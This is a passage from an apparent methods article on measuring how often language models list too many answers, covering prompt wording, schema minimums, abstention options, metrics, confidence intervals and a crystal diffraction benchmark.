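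A model can also split one answer into several. In one document, a passage from a novel contains three quotations. gpt-oss-20b broke two of them in half and returned five entries, so it over-predicted by two even though every entry was real dialogue from the passage. Splits like these made up between 5.5% and 9.8% of the surplus entries, depending on the prompt. Asking for each quotation in full would at least make clear what counts as one answer.

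Finally, the scorer has to be able to parse the answer. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the experiment, often wrote its list inside a copy of the formatting instructions. The scorer couldn't parse these lists and treated them as empty, which lowered the model's over-prediction rate. When the prompt stated no count, the rate was 30.9% with this scorer and 52.8% with a more lenient one.

### Adding a count to the prompt

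*Padding to k*, the October 2026 study by Barali and Paudel, is the most direct test of how stating a number affects the list a model produces. It uses 558 documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. The researchers registered their plan before the full experiment and tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Each prompt included a schema, a formal description of the output format, which can set a minimum or maximum number of entries. The requested number of items, $k$, was 1, 3 or 5. In some runs, the schema stated a minimum that the model could ignore. In others, the text-generation software also enforced the minimum by preventing the list from ending early. The over-prediction rates below cover requests for three or five items where the document contained fewer than requested. The last column covers documents with at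 least one item.

| Prompt | Over-prediction rate | Share of true items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum of *k* shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to *k*" in words | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly *k*" in words | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Minimum of *k* shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a line saying fewer items are fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum of *k* enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
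| The same, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Showing a minimum added 0.62 entries to the average list. It clearly lengthened the lists of six of the eight models, all but the two smallest. The extra entries were hard to spot because most were real text from the document, though not what the prompt requested. Nearly half of all surplus entries would pass a check that each entry appears in the source.

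Models often over-predict even when the prompt states no count, at a rate of 34.5%. To exclude those errors, Barali and Paudel looked at documents for which a model had given the right number of entries without a stated count. Adding a minimum to the prompt made 35.2% of these lists too long, while adding a maximum did so for only 5.0%. In a further control, with documents that already contained at least $k$ items, the minimum didn't lengthen lists at all. Models seem to pad their lists when they can't reach the stated number with correct items, not whenever the prompt includes a number.

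The wording "up to $k$" in the prompt raised the over-prediction rate by about eight points. It also made the average list shorter, mainly by cutting very long ones, so an evaluator who looked only at average length would conclude that the wording had reduced padding.

The line allowing fewer items was "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones". It removed the average effect of the minimum, leaving lists 0.77 entries shorter than with no count. But models also missed more true items (24.3% instead of 17.0%), and the line didn't work for every model, as Qwen3.5-27B still over-predicted on 42.2% of lists, up from 23.1% with no count.

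These differences can change which model looks best. With no count, Gemma 4 31B over-predicted on 14.4% of lists, the lowest rate of the eight models, and Olmo 3.1 32B on 42.2%. With a minimum in the schema, Gemma's rate rose to 62.5%, the third highest, and Olmo's to 57.8%. Anyone who compared the two using only the second prompt would wrongly conclude that Gemma usually over-predicts more than Olmo.

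Some software re-asks the model, with an error message, when an answer violates the schema. Barali and Paudel did this once whenever a model gave fewer entries than the displayed minimum. Among the re-asked answers on documents with too few items, Qwen3.5-9B had over-predicted on 10.0% before the retry and did so on 69.0% after it. For Kimi K3, a larger hosted model, the rate went from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the original answers were short because the document had little to extract, and the models padded them after seeing the error message. Automatic retries could therefore create much of the over-prediction that the test is supposed to measure.

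Letting a model reason before it answered didn't reduce over-prediction. With a minimum shown, Qwen3.5-9B over-predicted on 43–47% of lists without thinking and 81–83% with it. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose only from 61.8% to 66.1%, and its lists did not get longer on average. A search for key phrases in Qwen's reasoning found mentions of having too few items in 88–89% of its padded answers, so an undetected shortage can't explain the extra entries in those answers.

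The main result also held on commercial hosting services, where six additional open-weight models and three of the original eight all gave longer lists when they saw a minimum. Barali and Paudel didn't test closed models, which might behave differently. Only 0.3% of the 9,542 real schemas they examined set a minimum of two or more for a list of text entries or records. But someone writing an evaluation prompt may well know the number of answers and be tempted to mention it.

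### Related experiments on stated counts

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) tested six closed models on a similar problem. The models looked for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English, and each passage had three to seven errors. Some prompts stated the true number of errors, while others stated two more or two fewer.

Raising the number of errors stated in the prompt by four, from the low value to the high one, increased the count reported by the two GPT models and two Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7 errors. The counts from the two Gemini models rose by only about 0.2 and 0.1, though these models reported too few errors with every prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number, correcting "theirselves" to "themselves". When told there were six, it reported the same error and five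 unsupported ones, four of them about nonexistent spaces before punctuation.

Stating the number of errors in the prompt can also hide over-prediction. GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 errors too many when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt overstated the true number by two, the model reported exactly two too many for every passage. When the prompt gave the true number, the model's count was almost always right. Its F1 based only on the number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right parts of the text stayed at about 0.20. An evaluator who states the true count would therefore conclude that GPT-5.4 hardly over-predicts. Yang recommends not stating a count, and reporting count-based scores only alongside scores that check which errors the model found.

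In an older experiment, Ivgi and colleagues asked models from the Pythia, Llama and OLMo families for 25 answers to questions that had at most 15. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", though the rings have only five. Larger models gave more correct answers than smaller ones but also invented more. The researchers treated the invented answers as a response to uncertainty. Their main prompt makes uncertainty hard to separate from pressure to reach 25, since it required extra answers even from a model that knew every correct answer.

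A cap on the number of answers makes over-prediction harder to measure, because it shortens lists whether or not the model has become better at judging its answers. It can also make two models look alike when their uncapped lists would differ greatly in length. A cap may still be a good way to clean up output. Barali and Paudel report that a hard cap of three items in Qian's study raised precision for one type of entity from 0.060 to 0.381.

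### Is padding just instruction following?

The prompt tells the model to list the true requests in an email and to return three entries, which is impossible if the email contains only one request. A model that pads its list to three may be following the schema. In that case, its extra answers are not evidence about its uncertainty, and it seems unfair to call them a failure. Barali and Paudel accept that instruction following partly explains the extra answers.

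They decided before the experiment that the instruction to list the items should take priority over the schema's minimum. The instruction concerns the particular document, while developers write a schema once for a whole system and can't know what each document will contain. A short list is also correct, whereas a padded one is wrong even though it passes every formatting check. If the minimum took priority, even invented entries would count as acceptable. They add that their main measure, how much the minimum changes the list's length, doesn't depend on this choice.

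They also point out that seven of the eight models gave shorter lists once the prompt said that fewer items were fine, so most were able to stop. But this is weak evidence against the objection, because a model that stops when the prompt allows it is also following instructions.

The "N/A" results are harder to attribute to instruction following. A model can satisfy both the minimum and the instruction to list only real items by filling the empty places with "N/A", yet 51.0% of the lists still contained too many items. Some would have been too long anyway, but Barali and Paudel still found padding in 29.2% of lists when they looked only at documents for which the model had given the right number of entries without a count. Instruction following probably explains a large part of the effect, but not all of it.

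Yang's experiment can't settle the question either because, as Yang acknowledges, it can't distinguish following an instruction from copying a number or from anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen.

Under each of these explanations, a stated number changes the length of the list for reasons other than how likely the answers are to be correct. An evaluator who wants a calibration signal can avoid this problem by removing the number, without knowing which explanation is right.

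### Offering a way to decline

Over-prediction can show that a model adds candidates instead of abstaining only if the model has a real opportunity to abstain. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) shows how much the answer format affects whether models abstain. Thirteen models had to describe public reaction to social media posts. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the models couldn't see the text of any reply, so any description of people's opinions was made up.

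GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose, and never did so on a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field. When the form required an answer and didn't offer these options, it made up a reaction in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models did so in every trial with this form. An evaluator who used only one of the forms would conclude either that GPT-5.5 almost never abstains or that it almost always does, depending on the form.

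Giving models the option to decline doesn't always stop them from making up answers. The nine open-weight models still did so in 60% to 100% of trials. Gemma 4 26B declined in 40% of its trials, so Usman's claim that all nine ignored the option is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up answers 90% of the time. In *Padding to k*, the two smallest models also made little use of "N/A", padding 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B used it much more, which cut its padding rate from 97.2% to 24.3%, but the share of true items it missed rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. A low over-prediction rate can therefore come from declining too readily.

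The type of field also matters. In another of Usman's tests, models filled in a form about a customer's phone call that had no transcript. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because it had to choose from a fixed set of values. It never invented a quotation, and wrote "no quote available" in the text field instead. For a list of complaints with a minimum length, it invented content in only 3 of 20 trials. This is some evidence that the strongest closed models pad lists less than the open-weight models that Barali and Paudel tested, though the sample is very small.

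Some models decline to answer even when the form doesn't allow it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form about public reaction in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. In the phone call test, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a form of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". The evaluator should count these responses as explicit abstentions, although a scorer that looks only for the expected list would record them as technical failures.

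A test of abstention is more informative if it includes questions with no correct answer. Barali and Paudel included 105 documents that contained none of the requested items. When the prompt gave no count, models listed at least one item 34.9% of the time. Requiring at least one entry raised this to 82.4%, and allowing "N/A" reduced it to 30.0%. Any item a model lists for these documents is surplus, so the evaluator doesn't have to worry that the answer key is missing an item.

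Ivgi and colleagues created questions with no correct answer by replacing the subjects of real questions with invented names. One asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, who doesn't exist. The models never declined to answer, and invented titles and other false facts accounted for about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. But the prompts stated that the 25 items existed, so they tested whether a model would reject a false claim as well as whether it would abstain.

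Unanswerable questions also change the incentive to guess. Abstaining can't be the best choice under F1 if every question has an answer, but it can be if some don't and the evaluator gives an empty list full marks on those. Take the earlier example of four candidates with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for which the best list had an expected F1 of 0.47. Suppose the model now thinks there is a probability $q$ that the question has no correct answer, and that the four probabilities apply only if it has one. An empty list has an expected score of $q$, while the best non-empty list has an expected score of $0.47(1-q)$. The model should return the empty list when

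$$q > \frac{0.47}{1.47} \approx 0.32.$$

A model that assumes every question has an answer sets $q$ to zero, so the prompt should mention that some have none.

### A procedure for writing the prompt

Based on these results, the prompt for the question about moonless planets could read: "List every planet in the Solar System that has no moons. You gain one point for each correct answer and lose one point for each wrong answer. Some questions in this test have no correct answer. If you don't think any answer is more likely right than wrong, return an empty list, which scores zero."

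1. **State the scoring rule.** With these points, the best list includes every answer that is more likely right than wrong, so a surplus answer reflects a misjudged probability or a failure to follow the rule. Without a stated rule, two models with identical beliefs could give lists of different lengths because they assume different penalties. Stating the rule doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it properly, since the models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained too little even when they knew the penalty.

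2. **State no count.** This rules out "exactly three", "up to three" and any minimum or maximum in the output format. The evaluator should also turn off automatic retries that reject short lists. If the format must include a minimum, the line saying that fewer items are fine is the best remedy tested so far, but the evaluator should check how each model responds to it and how many correct answers it then misses.

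3. **Offer an explicit way to decline.** An empty list is the simplest option when the format allows one. The scorer should treat "N/A", "none found" and a refusal in prose as the same response, and none of them should count towards the length of the list.

4. **Include some questions with no correct answer.** They should look like the others, and the prompt shouldn't imply that answers exist. The answerable questions are equally important as a control. In Usman's phone call test, all four closed models filled in every required field correctly when they had the transcript, which showed that those that had refused without it weren't simply refusing everything.

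## Computing the over-prediction rate

The over-prediction rate needs only two numbers per question: the length of the model's list and the length of the answer key. If a test has $N$ questions, and the model gives $\ell_i$ answers to question $i$ while the key has $k_i$, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i > k_i],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the list is longer than the key and 0 otherwise. This is how Xu and colleagues compute it for the diffraction benchmark, after they remove duplicates and one physically impossible answer from each list.

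Each question counts as 0 or 1, so the rate measures how often predicted lists are too long but not by how much.

### Other measures of list length

- The mean signed difference is the average of $\ell_i - k_i$, and the mean absolute difference is the average of $|\ell_i - k_i|$. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu and colleagues report both, along with the share of lists that have exactly the right length.
- The mean excess is the average of $\ell_i - k_i$ with negative values set to zero. Barali and Paudel report it next to the over-prediction rate.
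- The median size ratio is the median of $\ell_i / k_i$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QO-BENCH*, report it together with the share of lists more than twice as long as the key and the share that are empty. Their benchmark asks database-style questions about corporate news and ranks systems by recall, so they needed to check that no system was succeeding just by returning too much.
- The share of lists with every correct answer plus extras is the category that Gupta and colleagues call hedging. Unlike the others, it depends on which answers the list contains.

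A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a test has five questions, with 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 correct answers respectively. Model A gives 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 answers. Model B gives three answers to every question. Model C gives eight answers to the first question and one to each of the others.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-prediction rate | 0% | 60% | 20% |
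| Mean signed difference | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean excess | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Median size ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lists over twice the key's length | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Empty lists | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model C is the worst at matching list length to the number of correct answers, but its over-prediction rate is a third of B's. The rate counts C's list of eight the same as it would a list of two. The median size ratio is even less informative here, because it makes C's lists look too short and doesn't reflect the long one. C ranks last only on the mean absolute difference and the mean excess.

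When the prompt stated no count in Barali and Paudel's experiment, Qwen3.5-2B and Ministral 3 14B had similar over-prediction rates, at 55.1% and 50.2%, but Qwen's mean excess was 9.0 items and Ministral's was 2.1. The rate also doesn't change when a list that is already too long gets longer. Raising the schema's minimum from three items to five added 0.61 entries to the average list but only 0.8 percentage points to the over-prediction rate, because most of the affected lists were already over-predictions.

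The mean signed difference has the opposite weakness, because lists that are too long cancel out lists that are too short. In *SATA-BENCH*, Gemini 2.5 has a signed difference of −0.01, which looks perfect, but its lists are off by 0.88 options on average. The appendix describes the absolute difference as the absolute value of the average, but the published figures imply that anyone recomputing it should average the absolute values.

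The same surplus changes a ratio more when the key is short. One extra answer doubles the size ratio when the key has one answer but barely changes it when the key has ten. The cutoff also misses small surpluses, because a list counts only if it is more than twice as long as the key. A list of two answers doesn't count when one answer is correct, and when five are correct, only lists of at least eleven count.

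The hedging share is harder to interpret, because a model counts as hedging only when it finds every correct answer and adds extra ones. The weakest agent that Gupta and colleagues tested has the lowest share, 1.9%, compared with 10.3% for the best agent. But on the questions where each agent found every correct answer, both added extras about 13% of the time. The weakest agent's share is therefore lower because it rarely found every correct answer, not because it was less prone to adding extras.

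For most purposes, the over-prediction rate, the mean excess and the under-prediction rate work well together. The first shows how often lists are too long, the second shows how much surplus there is, and the third shows whether the model avoided long lists simply by giving ones that were too short.

### Recall divided by precision

Some benchmarks publish precision and recall but not list lengths. On a single question, the lengths can be partly recovered from these scores. If $t$ of the listed answers are correct, then recall is $t/k$ and precision is $t/\ell$, so

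$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{t/k}{t/\ell} = \frac{\ell}{k}.$$

The size ratio equals recall divided by precision, so the model over-predicts whenever recall is higher than precision. The earlier list of four planets has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its size ratio is 2.

The identity holds only if the model's list contains at least one correct answer. Otherwise, both scores are zero and the ratio is undefined, however many wrong answers the model listed.

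Dividing recall by precision also fails when the scores are averages. Suppose a model gives four answers, one of them right, to a question with one correct answer, and then gives a single right answer to a question with four. Its precision is 0.25 and then 1, and its recall is 1 and then 0.25. Both averages are 0.625, so their ratio is 1, even though one list is three answers too long and the other is three too short. In the diffraction benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average recall divided by its average precision is 1.48, while its average list is about twice as long as the average key. An evaluator therefore needs the scores for each question to compute the over-prediction rate.

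### The constant-length baseline

Model B always gives three answers, so it over-predicts on the 60% of questions whose keys have fewer than three. It would give three answers whether it was certain of all of them or had guessed them, so its over-prediction rate carries no information about its uncertainty.

This suggests a baseline for judging any model's rate. A rule that always gives $m$ answers over-predicts on every question whose key is shorter than $m$, so its rate is

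$$\text{baseline}(m) = \frac{\text{number of questions with } k_i < m}{N}.$$

For the five questions above, the baseline is 0% for one answer, 40% for two, 60% for three and 100% for four or more. The calculation uses only the answer key and doesn't require running a model.

The natural baseline is a rule that gives as many answers as the model does on average. That average is rarely a whole number, but the evaluator can mix two rules. Model A averages 1.8 answers, so its baseline gives two answers to a random 80% of questions and one answer to the rest. The baseline's expected over-prediction rate is 0.8 × 40%, or 32%. A's rate is 0%, so it clearly adjusts its lists to the questions. B's rate equals that of its baseline.

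Model C shows the weakness of this comparison. Its average of 2.4 answers is high only because of the list of eight. The baseline for that average is 48%, which makes the model's rate of 20% look like evidence of good judgment.

An evaluator who has the length of every list can make a stricter comparison by shuffling the model's lists among the questions. The expected rate after shuffling is the average of the constant-length baselines for the model's list lengths. C's list of eight is always too long and its lists of one never are, so its expected rate is 20%, the same as its actual rate. A's expected rate is (0% + 0% + 40% + 40% + 60%) / 5, or 28%, still far above its actual rate of 0%.

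Constant rules are also a useful check on the other measures. A rule that always gives two answers, the median length of the keys, has a mean absolute difference of 0.8 on this test, and C's is three times as large.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related comparison on questions with one correct answer. It compares a method that chooses how many candidate answers to show for each question with showing a fixed number throughout a dataset. On one dataset of questions about passages, the method's sets averaged 2.5 candidates with one model and 2.7 with another, but they contained the correct answer more often than fixed sets of three. The gain must come partly from showing more candidates on the questions that needed them. *MiRD* (2026) likewise argues that the size of a set should adapt to the difficulty of the question, and distinguishes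 this from enlarging all sets uniformly.

A model that beats the baseline is responding to something about the questions, but not necessarily to its own uncertainty. It may give two answers only because the question begins with "Which two countries".

### Empty and unreadable outputs

An empty list is never longer than the key, so every empty list lowers the over-prediction rate. That is reasonable if the model abstained, but misleading if it wrote a long list in a format the scorer couldn't parse.

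Xu and colleagues treat unreadable outputs as empty lists and don't retry them. GPT-5.4 had none, but Claude Opus 4.6 had 35 among its 250 outputs. The published over-prediction rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 31.2%, or 78 lists. Leaving out the unreadable outputs would raise the rate to 78 of 215, or 36.3%. If all 35 had contained lists that were too long, it would be 45.2%, so the true rate could lie anywhere between 31.2% and 45.2%. When more than a few outputs are unreadable, the rate among readable outputs and the upper bound are worth reporting too.

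Unreadable outputs can reverse the result of an experiment. Barali and Paudel's scorer treated Qwen3.5-0.8B's misformatted lists as empty. The share of the model's outputs that were unreadable rose from 54.2% with no count in the prompt to 67.4% with a minimum in the schema, so the minimum appeared to shorten its lists by 0.59 entries. But on the documents where the more lenient scorer could read the output under both prompts, the minimum raised the over-prediction rate by 7.4 points. Replies that reach their length limit cause a similar problem, because a scorer that drops the unfinished last entry may miss an over-prediction.

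Even genuinely empty lists complicate the other measures. Precision is undefined for a list with no answers, so Zhang and colleagues average it over the non-empty lists. One of their search systems returned an empty list for 90.2% of questions. Its average precision is 26.4%, well above its recall of 0.9%, but that precision covers only the few questions it answered. The size ratio is zero for an empty list, but undefined when the key is empty.

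A simple solution is to sort responses to answerable questions into five groups: longer than the key, the same length, shorter but not empty, abstentions, and unreadable. The five shares add up to 100%, and readers can combine them as they like. Questions with no correct answer should have their own figures, because any answer to them is an over-prediction.

Keeping abstentions separate is particularly important if the rate is meant to show whether a model pads its lists instead of abstaining. Suppose two models each over-predict on 20 of 100 questions, and one answers every question while the other abstains on 60. Both have a rate of 20%, but the second over-predicts on half of the questions it answers. The evaluator should report both the rate over all questions and the rate over non-empty lists. Gupta and colleagues don't separate abstentions from wrong answers on questions with a single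 answer, since they count a claim that no answer exists as fully incorrect.

### Results by key length

A model that always lists three answers over-predicts only when the key has one or two, so its over-prediction rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the test. Model B's rate is 60% on the five questions above, but it would be 0% on a test where every key had at least three answers.

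The mix of key lengths also affects the rates of models that do adjust their lists. Suppose a model over-predicts on 50% of questions with one correct answer and on 10% of questions with several. If 80% of the questions on a test have one correct answer, its overall rate is 42%. If only 20% do, the same model's rate is 18%. Anyone comparing rates from two tests should compute the rate for each key length first, then average those rates using the same mix of key lengths for both tests.

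The breakdown also shows opposite errors that an overall figure can hide. A model that is poor at judging how many answers a question has tends to give too many when the key is short and too few when it is long. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu and colleagues found that models fell further short as the number of correct answers grew. Part of such a pattern is unavoidable when a question has fixed options, because a model can't over-predict if every option is correct, and can under-predict on a one-answer key only by giving no answers.

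Dividing the questions in other ways can be just as informative. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model all the documents it needed, it returned an empty list on 17.1% of questions overall, but on 91.2% of those that asked which companies appeared in two different groups. It seldom abstained in this way on the rest, which the overall rate alone would not show.

Each group needs enough questions to support a conclusion. The diffraction benchmark has 86 questions with one correct answer, 79 with two and 85 with three or more. With 86 questions, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

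### Intervals for a rate

That margin comes from the usual formula for a share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample of all the questions that could have been on it. For a score of 0 or 1 per question, an observed rate $p$ over $n$ questions has the standard error and 95% interval

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

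If a model over-predicts on 60 of 200 questions, its over-prediction rate is 30%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%.

The formula breaks down when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Model A over-predicted on none of five questions, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though five questions could prove that the model never over-predicts. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $z = 1.96$, it is

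$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The interval for model A's over-prediction rate runs from 0% to 43%. When Barali and Paudel checked their answer key by hand, the lower of their two agreement rates, 35 of 40, had an interval from 74% to 95%.

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. They often aren't, for example when several questions concern the same document or are translations of each other. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

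$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in group}}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar{s}$ the average. On one reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. In the example with 200 questions, suppose they came from 40 documents with five questions each, and a model always did the same thing on all five. The test would then be only as informative as 40 questions, and the margin of error would grow from about 6 points to 14.

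If a model answers each of 200 questions five times, the evaluator has 200 independent observations, not 1,000, so each question's score should be the share of its five lists that are too long. Repetition still reduces the noise from the model's own variability, which can be considerable. When Barali and Paudel sent the same prompt twice, the verdict on over-prediction changed for up to 3% of prompts on their own hardware and up to 8% on a hosted service, even with the models set to choose the most likely text each time. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, because that changes the behavior under study.

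*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, which makes the published intervals too narrow. Its own method resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question aren't independent. Resampling, or bootstrapping, draws many new sets of questions at random from the original test, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the measure for each set. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Bootstrapping is also the easiest way to get an interval for the median size ratio, since the formulas above are for averages.

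### Intervals for a difference between two models

When two models answer the same questions, taking the difference between them on each question uses information that is lost when comparing their separate intervals. On some questions, nearly every model tends to list too many answers, and taking the difference cancels out this shared difficulty.

Suppose model D over-predicts on 60 of 200 questions and model E on 44, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the standard errors of 3.2 and 2.9 points combine to $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 2.9^2}$, or 4.4. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the models might not differ.

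Now suppose that both models over-predicted on 36 of the same questions. D alone did so on 24 and E alone on 8, and on the other 132 neither did. Only the 32 questions on which they disagree contribute to the difference. If D alone over-predicts on $b$ questions and E alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

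This is Miller's formula for paired differences applied to scores of 0 and 1. With $b = 24$ and $c = 8$, the standard error is 2.8 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 13, which excludes zero and so gives a clearer answer from the same data.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when they combine paired comparisons with repeated answers. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons and groups of related results.

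Pairing requires the results for each question, which many benchmarks don't publish. It also doesn't correct for making many comparisons. Seven models form 21 pairs, so about one pair would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all seven had the same underlying rate. Barali and Paudel fixed their five main comparisons in advance and corrected for testing all five.

### Willingness to list and ability to tell right from wrong

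A model can give long lists because it has a low threshold for including doubtful answers or because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. Weather forecasting and psychology both have established ways of separating these two causes.

Meteorologists who check forecasts of events such as rain use the frequency bias, the number of events forecast divided by the number observed. A forecaster who predicts rain on 30 days when it rains on only 20 has a frequency bias of 1.5. For lists of answers, the equivalent is the total length of the lists divided by the total length of the keys:

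$$\text{frequency bias} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

In the example with five questions, the over-prediction rate is 0.9 for model A, 1.5 for B and 1.2 for C. A value above 1 means that the model lists too many answers overall. A model with a value of 1 can still get every answer wrong, just as a forecaster can predict the right number of rainy days but get every date wrong. Its individual lists can also be too long or too short, because these errors can cancel out.

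Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, also measures ability. It treats each option as a separate decision. The hit rate $H$ is the share of correct options that the model selects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of incorrect options that it selects. The theory assumes that each option produces some evidence in its favor, and that this evidence follows one bell curve for incorrect options and another, with the same width but a higher mean, for correct options. The model selects every option whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

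Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8)$ is about 0.84. A higher $d'$ means that the model is better at telling right from wrong. A lower $c$ means that it is more willing to select an option.

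Suppose each question has ten options, three of them correct. The table lists two models with different hit and false-alarm rates, along with their over-prediction rates, assuming each option is an independent decision.

| | Cautious model | Liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Criterion | 0 | −0.64 |
| Expected list length | 3.8 | 5.7 |
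| Over-prediction rate | 58% | 95% |
| F1, pooled over questions | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The expected length is 3 × 0.80 + 7 × 0.20 = 3.8 for the cautious model and 3 × 0.93 + 7 × 0.42 = 5.7 for the liberal one. The two models distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well and differ only in their thresholds, but their over-prediction rates are far apart. Anyone ranking them by F1 would probably conclude that the cautious model has more knowledge.

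Models of unequal ability can likewise produce lists of equal length. A third model with a hit rate of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26 would also list 3.8 answers on average, but its sensitivity is only 1.06.

The cautious model over-predicts on most questions even though its criterion is neutral, because the wrong options outnumber the right ones. Even a modest false-alarm rate therefore adds more answers than misses remove. To list three answers on average, a model with this sensitivity would need a criterion of about 0.3, which would lower its hit rate to roughly 0.71 and its false-alarm rate to 0.13. A high over-prediction rate doesn't by itself show that a model has an unusually lenient criterion.

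The method suits tests such as *SATA-BENCH*, where every question has fixed options, but even there it has limits. If a model selects all the correct options or none of the wrong ones, $z$ is infinite, so analysts usually add half a selection to each count. The model may also set the number of options before selecting them, in which case its choices about each option aren't independent.

Open-ended tasks pose a more basic problem because they have no fixed set of wrong answers to count. Suppose a model finds 80% of the correct answers and adds two wrong ones to each list. If the evaluator assumes ten possible wrong answers, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 and the sensitivity is 1.68. If the evaluator assumes 1,000, the false-alarm rate is 0.002 and the sensitivity is 3.72. The model's lists are the same in both cases, so the difference in sensitivity comes only from the evaluator's assumption.

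One workaround is to pool the answers from all the tested models and treat them as the options. The results are then comparable only among models in the same test, and adding a new model can change every model's sensitivity. The frequency bias, precision and recall don't require a count of wrong options, so they still work when a model searches the web or writes diagnoses as free text. They describe how much a model lists and how much of it is right, but they can't fully separate its willingness to list answers from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

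## A worked comparison of seven models on crystal diffraction

Xu and colleagues asked seven models the same 250 questions about crystals in the diffraction benchmark behind the calibration proposal. Their results show that the over-prediction rate measures something that accuracy scores don't. The evidence that it measures uncertainty is much weaker, because the models' fixed habits, the scoring of equivalent answers and the wording of the prompt could all have affected the rates.

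### The task

When X-rays strike a powdered crystal, they scatter strongly at certain angles, so a plot of intensity against angle has a series of peaks. Each peak comes from one or more sets of parallel planes of atoms. Bragg's law connects the distance $d$ between neighbouring planes to the position of the peak:

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the X-rays and $2\theta$ is the angle on the plot's horizontal axis. Crystallographers label each set of planes with whole numbers called Miller indices, usually three of them. For example, the (100) planes cross the first axis of the crystal's repeating unit and run parallel to the other two, while the (001) planes cross the third axis.

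Peaks overlap when different planes have nearly the same spacing. Suppose a crystal's repeating unit is a box measuring 4.00 by 4.00 by 4.02 ångströms. With X-rays of 1.5406 ångströms, the (001) planes produce a peak at 22.09° and the (100) planes produce one at 22.21°. The two peaks merge on the plot, so a model asked about the merged peak should name both sets of planes.

For each question, the model received an image of the plot, the crystal's chemical formula and a structure file, which gives the dimensions of the repeating unit and the positions of its atoms. The model had to name every plane that contributes to the tallest peak. A program could calculate every answer correctly from the structure file alone, but Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether models could read the plot closely and work through the calculation themselves.

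They built the answer keys with such a program, pymatgen, an open-source Python library for materials analysis. Each key contains the planes behind every calculated peak within 0.30° of the plot's highest point. The prompt doesn't include this range, so a model that calculated every peak correctly could still give too many or too few planes by assuming a different range.

The keys may also include planes that contribute almost nothing to the diffraction pattern. The pymatgen source code discards a peak only if it is weaker than about one hundred-thousandth of the strongest, and Xu and colleagues describe no stricter limit. A model that sensibly ignores such a plane would miss part of the key.

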